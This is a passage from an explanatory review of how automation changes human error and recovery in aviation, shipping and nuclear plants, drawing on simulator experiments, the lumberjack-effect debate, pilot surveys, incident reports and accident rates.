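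At the start of the Iran war in early 2026, Windward counted more than 1,100 ships affected by interference in the Gulf in 24 hours. The naval information centre JMIC (2026) reported that the interference had become sporadic and localised by 12 April, but it had not ended. On 11 May, tracking data placed about 120 ships in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, moving at nearly 50 knots (Insurance Journal, *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate*, 2026).

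Some false positions were obviously wrong, such as a ship sailing through the desert at 50 knots, but others were more plausible. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reported false tracks in which ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. AIS rebroadcasts false positions, so they also appear on the displays of other ships, including any whose own GPS is working.

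An experienced crew may be able to navigate the Strait of Hormuz by sight, according to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Radar, compass bearings and depth soundings don't depend on satellites either. In October 2026 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised crews to practise using alternatives to GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). Some crews have a better receiver aboard but may hesitate to use it. Humphreys warned in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that insurers probably would not pay for a collision if the crew had relied on an unapproved device.

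Counts of affected ships are likely to miss the errors that are hardest to notice. Raymaker and colleagues analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a reported position if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 kilometres from the position predicted from the ship's previous motion. They found 31 persistent hotspots where many ships had such errors at once, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. These strict thresholds limit false alarms, but a position that drifted from the truth at half a nautical mile an hour, as the *Royal Majesty*'s did, could pass all three tests.

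## Simulator and laboratory experiments

In a simulator, experimenters introduce the fault themselves, so they know exactly when it begins. They can give the same fault to twenty pilots and count both those who catch it and those who miss it, which avoids the selection bias of accident reports. But most of the cockpit experiments did not vary the amount of automation, so they show how pilots lose track of the automation but not whether the same pilots would have done better with less of it.

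### Twenty pilots in a 737 trainer

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for it. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and air traffic control. In quiet moments, the experimenters asked what the pilot would do in situations there was no time to simulate.

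Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which controls engine power, switched on. Below 64 knots the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Three of them remembered it when asked directly, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand to be safe. The pilots were only describing what they would do, and some might have reacted correctly if they had felt the throttles move.

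On the final descent, the experimenters switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that shows whether an aircraft is too high or too low. Its indication and the steering guidance disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault. They did not time the delays, so we don't know how many pilots were slow or how long they took.

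Experienced pilots were less likely than trainees to enter a new target into the computer but forget to activate the mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees made this error at least once, nine times in all, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did, once each. The experienced pilots still had gaps in rarer situations, which regular flying gives little chance to practise.

### Where 747 pilots looked

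A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, including Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, ran the best-known experiment on this problem and published its main account in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) explains that the team designed the experiment to find out whether monitoring breaks down because pilots look in the wrong places or because they don't know what to expect. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines took part, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera system tracked their eyes.

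Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the detailed results. When the autopilot or autothrottle changes mode, a green box appears around the new mode's name on the main display. The team counted how often pilots failed to look at the name within 20 seconds:

| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
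| Selected by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

The pilots missed the less expected changes most often, but the differences were modest. They spent little time looking at the mode names overall. During an automatic approach, they spent about 2% of their viewing time on the mode names and 14% on the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level.

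Pilots also missed errors when they did look at the display. Three times during each flight, the experimenters made it show a mode that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. Pilots looked at the false mode on 31 occasions but called it out as an error only once. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have looked without taking in the mode's name, or may not have understood the modes well enough to see that it was wrong.

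The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cited Boeing research as showing that 30–40% of mode changes go undetected. This figure probably comes from the same experiment, but the eye-tracking data measured where pilots looked rather than whether they detected the change. Pilots who have just pressed a button may know which mode they chose without checking. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can be aware of information they have not looked at, and can look at information without becoming aware of it. The share of changes that pilots missed could therefore be higher or lower than 30–40%.

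One event in the experiment closely resembled Lützhöft and Dekker's delayed error. During the cruise, the aircraft went into a mode that would hold its altitude past the point where it should start to descend. This would make no difference until the top of the descent, when the aircraft would fly on level, as in Woods and Sarter's example of a surprise. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before then. Nine others had looked at the wrong mode during the cruise and did not change it. The remaining seven either had not looked or had gaps in their eye-tracking data.

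These pilots had plenty of time and the information was in front of them, so the result supports the idea that a dormant error can go uncorrected for a long time even when it would be easy to correct. But every pilot flew the same automation, so the team could not compare them with pilots who had to start each descent themselves, some of whom might have forgotten to.

Björklund and colleagues (2006) found similar gaps in a smaller experiment, which Mumaw and colleagues summarise. Six crews each flew a simulated 737 from Amsterdam to London twice. They were supposed to notice each mode change, check it on the display and say it aloud, so that both pilots knew about it. The crews called out 146 of the 521 changes on the 12 flights. In 114 of those 146 cases, the pilot spoke before looking at the display. A pilot who does this is reporting what they expect the automation to do, so the callout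 is useless as a check if the automation has done something else.

Missing an indication does not always harm the flight. When Dehais and colleagues (2017) tracked the eyes of 12 airline crews who had to abandon a landing, some pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at one of the main instruments, but the researchers found no overall effect on how well the crews flew. Most mode changes are routine and correct, so missing one usually does no harm. Eye-tracking can show that pilots have a poor chance of catching errors, but the resulting harm depends on how often the automation is in the wrong mode.

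### The lumberjack effect

To test whether more automation makes recovery harder, researchers compare systems with different amounts of automation. They began doing so in the early 1990s, and Layton, Smith and McCoy's 1994 study of flight planning was one of the first. Researchers usually rank the systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes over more of the noticing, analysing, deciding and acting. A hospital monitor that draws attention to abnormal symptoms has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the monitor also suggests a diagnosis, higher still if it recommends a treatment, and highest if it gives the drug as well.

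The "lumberjack effect" is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and lowers workload while it works, but makes performance drop further when it fails. For example, they expect a more automated navigation aid for surgeons to make operations faster and more accurate when it works, but to do more damage when it fails.

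The group tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and, separately, by how well people performed with them. They treated two systems as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for opposite orders.

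For example, an experiment with three systems has three pairs to compare. If people did worse with the more automated system in two pairs and better in one, tau is

(1 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ −0.33.

That is about the average the group found for performance after a failure:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
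| Situation awareness (knowing the state of the task and the system) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The first result is the most secure. The results for failures and situation awareness were statistically significant but less consistent. Five of the nine experiments on failure found that performance fell as the degree of automation rose, and four found no decline. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

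Tau describes the order of the results, not the size of the differences, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%. An experiment in which people took two seconds longer to respond could produce the same tau as one in which they failed completely.

The researchers also found that the trade-off became worse when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Their explanation is that people who still have to choose an action keep thinking about the situation, which prepares them to take over. On this view, a display that diagnoses a fault is safer than one that also shows the operator which button to press, at least when the system breaks down.

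The idea is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments reported how people performed after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who worked on the meta-analysis, co-authored both. Other laboratories would need to repeat the result before designers treated the line as a firm boundary. The group doubted that there is any safe middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

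The participants were also students in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts in only three. A student who has practised for an hour before the automation fails has little skill to lose and few other ways to control the system. Pilots and plant operators have years of training for failures, which might make the lumberjack effect smaller in real work. However, long experience of reliable automation could make them less watchful than a student who expects the experimenter to have planned a failure.

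### Nuclear operators who did not fall harder

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology tested the effect with participants more like real operators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalysed four experiments in nuclear power plant simulators, and the results made them doubt the whole approach of modelling levels of automation.

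In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers expected the operators to lose track of what was happening, and they found 17 probable episodes of this in the performance data, videos and interviews. After experts examined the episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected fall in performance had not occurred.

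Another experiment, from 1998, showed that the degree of automation can be hard to measure. Plant experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into more and less automated ones, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting with measurements. They counted how often automatic devices acted, added up how long they were active, and subtracted the work people did by hand. Different formulas ranked the scenarios differently, and almost any classification was possible. A rule about the effects of more automation is hard to apply if researchers cannot agree which of two real situations is more automated.

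The other two experiments varied how much of a written operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, at a French simulator, higher automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews.

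The second study used crews of licensed operators and became the centre of the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) gives a full account. Each crew worked with four versions of the procedure system, from manual to highly automated. They first tested the plant's pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing a series of valves. One valve stuck open, and the automation could not continue. The pressure relief system later came back into use twice, first after a disturbance and then after an automatic reactor shutdown. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.

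The crews' response times and task performance did not differ significantly between the versions, and their situation awareness scores rose with automation. If the lumberjack effect applied, crews with more automation should have handled the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. They had already questioned in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether the existing human performance data were suitable for such design decisions.

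Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their model. Their main objection was that only the valve failed, while the automation, a computer system that helped the crew with the procedure, kept working as designed. Better automation might well help people deal with a broken valve without contradicting their prediction about what happens when the automation itself fails. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the crews had gained anything from automation.

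The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant readings had been, then comparing their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues also criticised this measure, pointing out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. This is a strong objection to the finding that awareness improved, because the lumberjack model is about whether people know the current state of the system when something goes wrong, and a questionnaire filled in afterwards is a poor way to measure that.

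Another objection was that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the degree of automation had no effect. These values make a large effect in this setting unlikely but don't rule out a small one, which could still matter in a plant where mistakes can have severe consequences.

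The crews, however, reported working less well with the more automated versions and feeling more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought this evidence deserved more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning replied that it might reflect unfamiliarity with the system or a dislike of automation. Both readings are possible, since operators may sense that they would struggle in a harder situation than the one they faced, but people also often distrust new equipment that turns out to work well.

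Jamieson and Skraaning compared their results with those of four earlier experiments on air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military personnel in fairly realistic settings. The earlier results were mixed. The 2014 meta-analysis cites the experiment with airline pilots as an example of the trade-off, in which more automation helped until it failed. The experiment with controllers and one of the two with military personnel found no significant decline after a failure. However, that military experiment had only six participants, and its results leaned towards the lumberjack effect without reaching significance (p = 0.16). The effect therefore seems reasonably well supported among novices in laboratories but unsettled among professionals.

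### What counts as a failure

The argument over the stuck valve led to a wider debate. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson published an article on what researchers should mean by "automation failure", and the journal printed 15 commentaries on it. They thought that the usual definition, in which the automatic system itself breaks down, was too narrow, and that counting everything an operator finds unexpected was too broad. They proposed three main categories:

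- **Elementary failures** happen within the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- **Systemic failures** happen when the automation works as designed but something connected to it goes wrong, such as a sensor that supplies false data.
- **Interaction breakdowns** come from a poor fit between the automation and its users, such as a hidden mode or misleading advice.

They listed people's slips and misunderstandings separately, including those that come from poor training or excessive workload.

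This distinction matters for Lützhöft and Dekker's claim because few of the accidents that support it involved an elementary failure. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot steered accurately by a false position, and MCAS on the 737 MAX responded as designed to data from a faulty sensor. Both fit the systemic category. We can learn little about such cases from an experiment in which the automation stops working, since a crew that loses its autopilot at least knows which system to replace. Even one of Jamieson and Skraaning's strongest critics, who agreed with Wickens and colleagues on most other points, accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures.

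Systemic failures are also rare in experiments. One of the commentaries reviewed research on automated driving and sorted 93 automation failures into the new categories. In 82 of them, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, while only two were systemic. In many of the studies, the car hands back control and the experimenters measure how well the driver takes over. Drivers in these studies may respond differently from a crew whose automation keeps using wrong data with no sign of a problem.

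The critics objected that some of the categories overlap, since an operator may misunderstand a system because of bad training, a confusing design or both. They also pointed out that there is no evidence yet that people respond differently to each type of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this second point and said they were studying systemic failures in the nuclear simulator to look for such evidence. They were less patient with Dekker and Woods, who wanted the discussion to start from their own account of strong, silent machines that are hard to direct. Skraaning and Jamieson enjoyed the stories but doubted that the account led to ideas an experiment could test.

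"Silent" and "strong" are vague terms that need a measurement before anyone can vary them, which makes an experiment harder to design but not impossible. An experimenter could make automation more silent by removing a message about what it is doing, or stronger by letting it override the operator.

Another commentary raised a problem that affects almost all this research. Experimenters usually present several failures in one session, at random. People often miss the first failure but detect later ones more easily because they have learned to expect them. This makes them look better at detecting failures than they would be in a job where the automation fails once in several years. The randomness, however, makes them look worse. Real automation tends to fail in particular conditions, such as icing or a blocked antenna, and experienced operators learn to watch it more closely then, which participants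 facing random failures can't do. Nobody knows which distortion is larger.

### The time from error to consequence

None of the experiments described here measured how the delay between an error and its harmful effect changes with the amount of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis did not include this delay as a variable. In most of the experiments, the experimenters fixed the delay in advance by deciding when the fault would begin and when it would start to cause harm.

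Several experiments recorded part of the time needed for recovery. The 747 team recorded whether pilots looked at a mode within 20 seconds, and the nuclear researchers measured how quickly people detected or responded to a problem. These results are relevant to detection time (D) and correction time (C) but don't include the time available (L), so they can't show whether the recovery window grew or shrank.

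Leaving out the time available to respond could change an experiment's conclusion. Suppose people using a simple system need 60 seconds to notice and correct a fault, and have 90 seconds before it does harm. People using a more automated system need 120 seconds, but the automation holds off the harm for ten minutes. An experiment that compared only response times would find that automation had doubled them, even though the second group would have eight minutes to spare and the first only 30 seconds. If the automation had instead hidden the fault for those ten minutes, the second group might have no time left to correct it.

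The lumberjack experiments therefore test only the third part of Lützhöft and Dekker's claim, that recovery becomes harder, and they test it mainly for sudden breakdowns. They also vary the degree of automation, which is different from autonomy. A system that chooses and carries out every action may need a new instruction each minute, while a simple autopilot can hold a heading for five hours without one. The 747 scenario with the wrong mode during cruise came closest to testing the rule about delay. A full test would have needed a second group, flying with automation that required confirmation before each change of altitude, and would have measured time from the moment the mode became wrong.

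## Surveys, incident reports and accident rates

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate how often automation surprises pilots on ordinary flights, which experiments with planted faults can't show. They asked each pilot about the last time he or she had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" and estimated from the answers that a pilot has about three surprises a year. The median pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights.

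Most of the surprises were minor. One pilot described how programming a new approach while already flying one may send the aircraft back to where the procedure begins. In about 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and only one surprise led to damage. De Boer and Hurts estimated that once every one to three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex control modes and during duty periods of over eight hours.

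Sarter and Woods had earlier collected accounts of automation surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, which has more autonomy and authority than the aircraft in their first studies. Such a collection doesn't count the flights without a surprise, so it can't show how often surprises happen.

### Complacency or sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch questionnaires to compare two explanations of why surprises happen. The first is complacency, in which operators trust a reliable system too much, check it less, and so miss the moment when it goes wrong. The second is sensemaking, in which pilots fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. Preventing surprises might mean improving pilots' monitoring habits if the cause is complacency, or making the automation easier to understand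 and preparing crews for ambiguous situations if the sensemaking explanation is right.

De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each explanation and compared them with the pilots' answers:

| Question | If complacency is right | If sensemaking is right | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall after the surprise? | Considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, 9% a large fall |
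| Who or what revealed it? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alarm, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, 24% a wrong input, 19% lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that sensemaking fitted better on all three points. Their evidence is weaker than the table suggests, particularly on causes. The most commonly reported cause was a malfunction, which neither explanation predicts. They counted this answer as a sign of poor understanding because certified aircraft systems rarely break. They may be right about most of these cases, but they did not check any against maintenance records.

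They also reported that too much trust played a part in only 12% of cases, but that figure is a share of the 315 reasons the pilots gave (38 of 315). The 63% for malfunctions can only be a share of the 180 surprises. Measured the same way, too much trust played a part in 21% of surprises, about the same as lack of knowledge.

The wording of the question partly explains why 89% of pilots reported noticing the surprise themselves. Pilots who try to remember exclaiming at the automation will recall occasions when they noticed something, and they can't report a deviation that nobody noticed. Their answers also don't show how late they noticed, and a complacent pilot might well be the first to see the aircraft turn the wrong way. Whichever explanation is correct, a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours has good reason not to change how much he trusts a system after one odd episode.

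Self-reports can't settle the matter, because complacency concerns where pilots were directing their attention before the surprise, and people are bad at reporting their own inattention. De Boer and Dekker acknowledged that pilots might remember events that turned out well, or prefer to think they had solved the problem themselves, and that volunteers might have had more surprises than other pilots. The two explanations can also both be true. A pilot may check a mode less often because it has always been right, and also misunderstand what it does.

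Other researchers tested pilots' knowledge directly and found better evidence of gaps in it. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprises in which the automation had worked properly, and asked what had caused them. They received 178 usable replies.

In the easiest case, a controller ordered a sharp turn and the aircraft overshot the radio beam leading to the runway. 83% of the pilots gave only correct explanations. A pilot flying by hand would have overshot for the same reason. In the hardest case, the crew had programmed the descent properly but the aircraft still missed the required altitudes. Only 21% of pilots explained this correctly, because the answer depends on calculations that the flight computer does not display. In another case, the aircraft did not respond to a change of runway,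 and 29% of pilots explained why correctly.

Pilots with more flying hours or more experience of automation did no better. Fewer than 5% of the pilots had said they knew little about automation. Mauro and colleagues concluded that understanding falls as automation becomes more complex, but they ranked the complexity of the cases by their own judgement, and some cases may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time. The results still suggest that ordinary flying does not fill these gaps in understanding. Similarly, experienced pilots in the 737 simulator did well at routine tasks and badly at rare ones.

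### What crews report after an incident

Pilots in the United States can report incidents confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched its airline reports from 2012 and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the crew. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed.

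The timing of these surprises partly fits Lützhöft and Dekker's account. About 55% came during arrival and approach, and 13% during cruise. Trippe and Mauro suggest that crews rely heavily on the automation while preparing to land, so they discover problems that had been dormant since earlier in the flight. But crews are also busier near an airport and make new errors there. The researchers did not measure how long each problem had existed, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the errors were made earlier in the flight.

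Pilots' own actions set off about two-thirds of the surprises whose origin the researchers could identify. In about half of those cases, the crew was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. A late change of route or runway forces pilots to reprogram the computer with little time to check their entries, as happened at Cali.

Controllers spotted 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did, but in the Dutch survey no controller had discovered a surprise. The difference may come from how each study gathered its cases. Filing an ASRS report can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation, so pilots have an extra reason to file when a controller has caught them off course. The true share of surprises that controllers notice first probably lies between the two results.

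The crews usually had more than one way to recover. Where the researchers could tell how the crew was flying before and after, 45% of crews switched to manual control and 55% recovered with some automation still on. Nearly half kept the same level of automation throughout. This is evidence that pilots can often redirect the automation without switching it off, at least in incidents they survive and report.

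### Checks that rarely find anything

A joint working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers carried out a much broader review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. PARC/CAST (2013), named after the two committees that set up the group, drew on 734 ASRS reports, 20 major incidents, 26 accidents and data from 9,155 normal flights that trained observers had watched. Sarter and Woods were members of the group, so its conclusions are not wholly independent of theirs.

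Investigators had identified mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents and found that pilots were out of the loop in more than half. The group had picked accidents that involved managing the flight path, so these percentages do not apply to all accidents. The group also warned that the number of reports about a problem does not show how often the problem occurs.

This selection affects the observed flights much less. Crews dealt with an equipment malfunction on 20% of them, and only 10% went as originally planned and programmed, so correcting the plan or working around a fault is a normal part of the job. Malfunctions occurred in over half of the major incidents but only 15% of the accidents, which the group took as a sign that crews usually manage them.

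The observers also found that many crews skipped or shortened the checks on what they had entered in the flight computer, and that this rarely affected the flight path. Pilots learn from such experience that careful checking has little benefit, which is true on most flights, but the check exists for the rare flight on which the entry is wrong. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was changing its training to encourage more suspicion.

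Accident investigators found similar habits at sea. ECDIS, an electronic chart system, continuously shows a ship's position on a digital chart and can sound an alarm if danger lies ahead. After a series of groundings involving such systems, British and Danish investigators interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in 2018 for MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021).

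Users agreed unanimously that seeing their position in real time made navigation much safer. According to Seatrade Maritime, the main benefit they reported was saving time, because officers no longer had to plot positions by hand and could do other safety work instead. But in DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the two agencies wrote that frequent false alarms had eroded users' confidence, and that most users disabled or ignored the alarms.

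The officers on the *Royal Majesty* trusted a silent alarm that could not detect their error. Many ECDIS users instead hear alarms so often that they struggle to distinguish a real warning, which also slows detection. The full study, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, notes that false alarms are most frequent in narrow channels, where the crew is already looking out of the window. Alarms are less of a nuisance in open and coastal waters, where a lone officer needs them more, but accident investigators had found them disabled there too.

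Checking the position by another method seldom revealed a discrepancy, so some officers considered it counterproductive. The officers who fully saw the point had experienced faulty charts or disrupted satellite signals. An easier check is to lay the radar picture over the chart, which shows at a glance whether the coastlines match. Many officers preferred this, but some inspectors did not accept it and wanted to see positions plotted by hand. The study is good evidence of how officers use these systems, but it covered 31 ships and did not count errors, so it can't show whether electronic charts lead to more or fewer groundings.

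### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

Airbus sorts passenger and cargo jets into four generations, largely by cockpit technology. The table combines Airbus' descriptions of each generation with accident rates from its *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026). If automation had only replaced old errors with equally dangerous new ones, the most automated jets should be no safer than the rest. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

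| Generation and first year of service | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1952) | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 (1964) | More capable autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 (1980) | Electronic displays, flight computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 (1988) | Computer-controlled flight with limits on what pilots can make the aircraft do | 0.04 | 0.10 |

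Each rate is an average over ten years. The figures for the first two generations come from the last years in which they made more than a million flights a year, so they describe a much earlier period with worse airports, weather forecasts and engines. The comparison between the third and fourth generations is fairer, because both cover 2016 to 2025. In that period, the fourth generation, which is the most automated, had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight as the generation before it.

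The fourth generation also has the automation with the most authority. Its computers can stop a pilot from raising the nose too far or banking too steeply. Over the whole record, fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight were 91% less frequent than on the third generation, and the fourth generation had none in the last ten years. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits this to the automatic limits. If more authority made automation more dangerous on balance, we would expect the fourth generation to have a worse accident record.

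Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, so the two crashes involving MCAS raise the accident rate of the less automated group, but only slightly. Third-generation aircraft made about 14 million flights in 2025, and at that pace two accidents in ten years add about 0.014 accidents per million flights.

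Both manufacturers also left out the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established its cause. The airline association IATA included it and counted eight fatal accidents that year, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), whereas Airbus counted three. IATA still found that the overall accident rate had fallen, from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights. Including the Air India crash would raise the fourth generation's ten-year average only slightly.

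### How much of the improvement automation explains

The generations differ in more than their automation. Newer aircraft tend to have more reliable engines, and older ones often carry cargo. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. One collided with a military helicopter, another veered off a runway and the third lost an engine on take-off. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the ages of the last two, both cargo aircraft, as 32 and 34 years. Nothing in either company's summary suggests that better flight automation would have prevented their accidents.

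Comparing two similar aircraft removes some of these differences. The Boeing 737 models introduced in the late 1990s and the original Airbus A320 family do much the same work for similar airlines, but the 737 belongs to the third generation and the A320 to the fourth. In Boeing's figures, their lifetime hull-loss rates are almost the same, at 0.16 per million departures for the 737 and 0.17 for the A320. The A320 started flying about ten years earlier, when accidents were more common, so it may have some safety advantage that these rates don't show. But the large gap between the generations does not appear in this comparison, which suggests that much of it comes from older aircraft and harder operations.

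Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 72% in twenty years. Fourth-generation aircraft can't account for the whole fall. By 2025 they were making 59% of all flights. Even if nobody had flown them twenty years earlier and they never lost control, replacing 59% of the flights would have cut the rate by only 59%, assuming the other aircraft stayed as safe as before. The rest must have come from other changes, such as better training and the retirement of second-generation jets.

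Equipment could explain nearly all of the fall in crashes into terrain. The rate of fatal accidents of this kind fell by 94% over the same period, while the share of flights lacking a flight computer, a terrain warning system or both fell from 32% to 1%, a drop of 97%. If almost all such crashes had happened to aircraft without the full equipment, the rate would have fallen by about as much as it did. This doesn't prove that the equipment was responsible, because airlines that were slow to install it may also have had weaker training.

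Terrain warnings shorten detection time without controlling the aircraft, so they address the problem that Lützhöft and Dekker described. The reduction in terrain accidents therefore can't show that giving a machine more autonomy over the controls makes flying safer.

Airbus itself gives much of the credit to regulation, training and safety culture. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate for all jets was 60% lower from 2016 to 2025 than in the ten years before. Over those two decades, airlines also collected more data on ordinary flights and taught crews to work together better. No published rate separates these influences, and a controlled comparison is impossible because airlines introduced the changes together.

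Ship losses show a similar trend, though the data are even less detailed. Allianz, an insurer, counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. Losses fell while satellite positioning and electronic charts were spreading through the fleet, so these tools clearly did not cause a general rise in losses. But ships also sink in storms and burn, and owners have scrapped many old vessels. The totals don't separate ships by how automated their bridges are.

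Waymo's driverless cars provide a large record of automation with nobody aboard to take over. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that a system can be safer than human drivers even without a driver ready to recover from its mistakes, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. The cars still make errors that a human driver probably would not. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

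### Frequent surprises and rare accidents

Surprises can be frequent while accidents remain very rare, because few surprises do any harm. Boeing counted 33.1 million jet departures in 2025. If pilots everywhere had surprises as often as the Dutch pilots, about 300,000 of those flights would have included one, even counting only one pilot per flight. Boeing recorded 36 accidents that year, many of them minor collisions on the ground or tails scraping the runway. Even if surprises had caused all 36, only about one surprise in 8,000 would have led to an accident.

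In the Dutch survey, one of the about 200 surprises that pilots described led to damage. The damage may have been too slight to count as an accident, or the pilot may have described a memorable event instead of the latest one. Even without these doubts, a rate can't be estimated from a single case. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how often surprises end in disaster, though it gives a reasonable idea of how common they are.

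The surveys and incident reports support the first part of Lützhöft and Dekker's claim, that automation changes the errors people make. Pilots regularly misunderstand modes and flight computers that did not exist on older aircraft. The incident reports also show that crews often notice their errors late, but without a comparison group of less automated aircraft, the reports can't show that automation makes crews notice later.

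Accident rates contradict the stronger statement that adding automation to reduce the influence of human weaknesses "does not work", at least as a general rule. Pilots often lose track of the ground or lose control of an aircraft because of human limitations, and both kinds of accident are now far rarer on aircraft with equipment designed to prevent them. How much of the improvement is due to automation is uncertain, but terrain warnings very likely contributed. The surveys fit a weaker reading well, that automation can't remove one set of errors without introducing some others.

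Falling accident rates don't show whether the remaining errors are harder to recover from, as the lumberjack effect would predict. The fatal accident rate for fourth-generation aircraft is about 29% of the rate for the third generation. Crews on the newer aircraft might make 29% as many dangerous errors and correct the same proportion, or they might make a seventh as many and leave twice the proportion uncorrected. Observers on ordinary flights could help distinguish these possibilities by recording when each error began, when someone noticed it and how automated the aircraft was.

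## Trials of remedies: clearer feedback, training and automatic rescue

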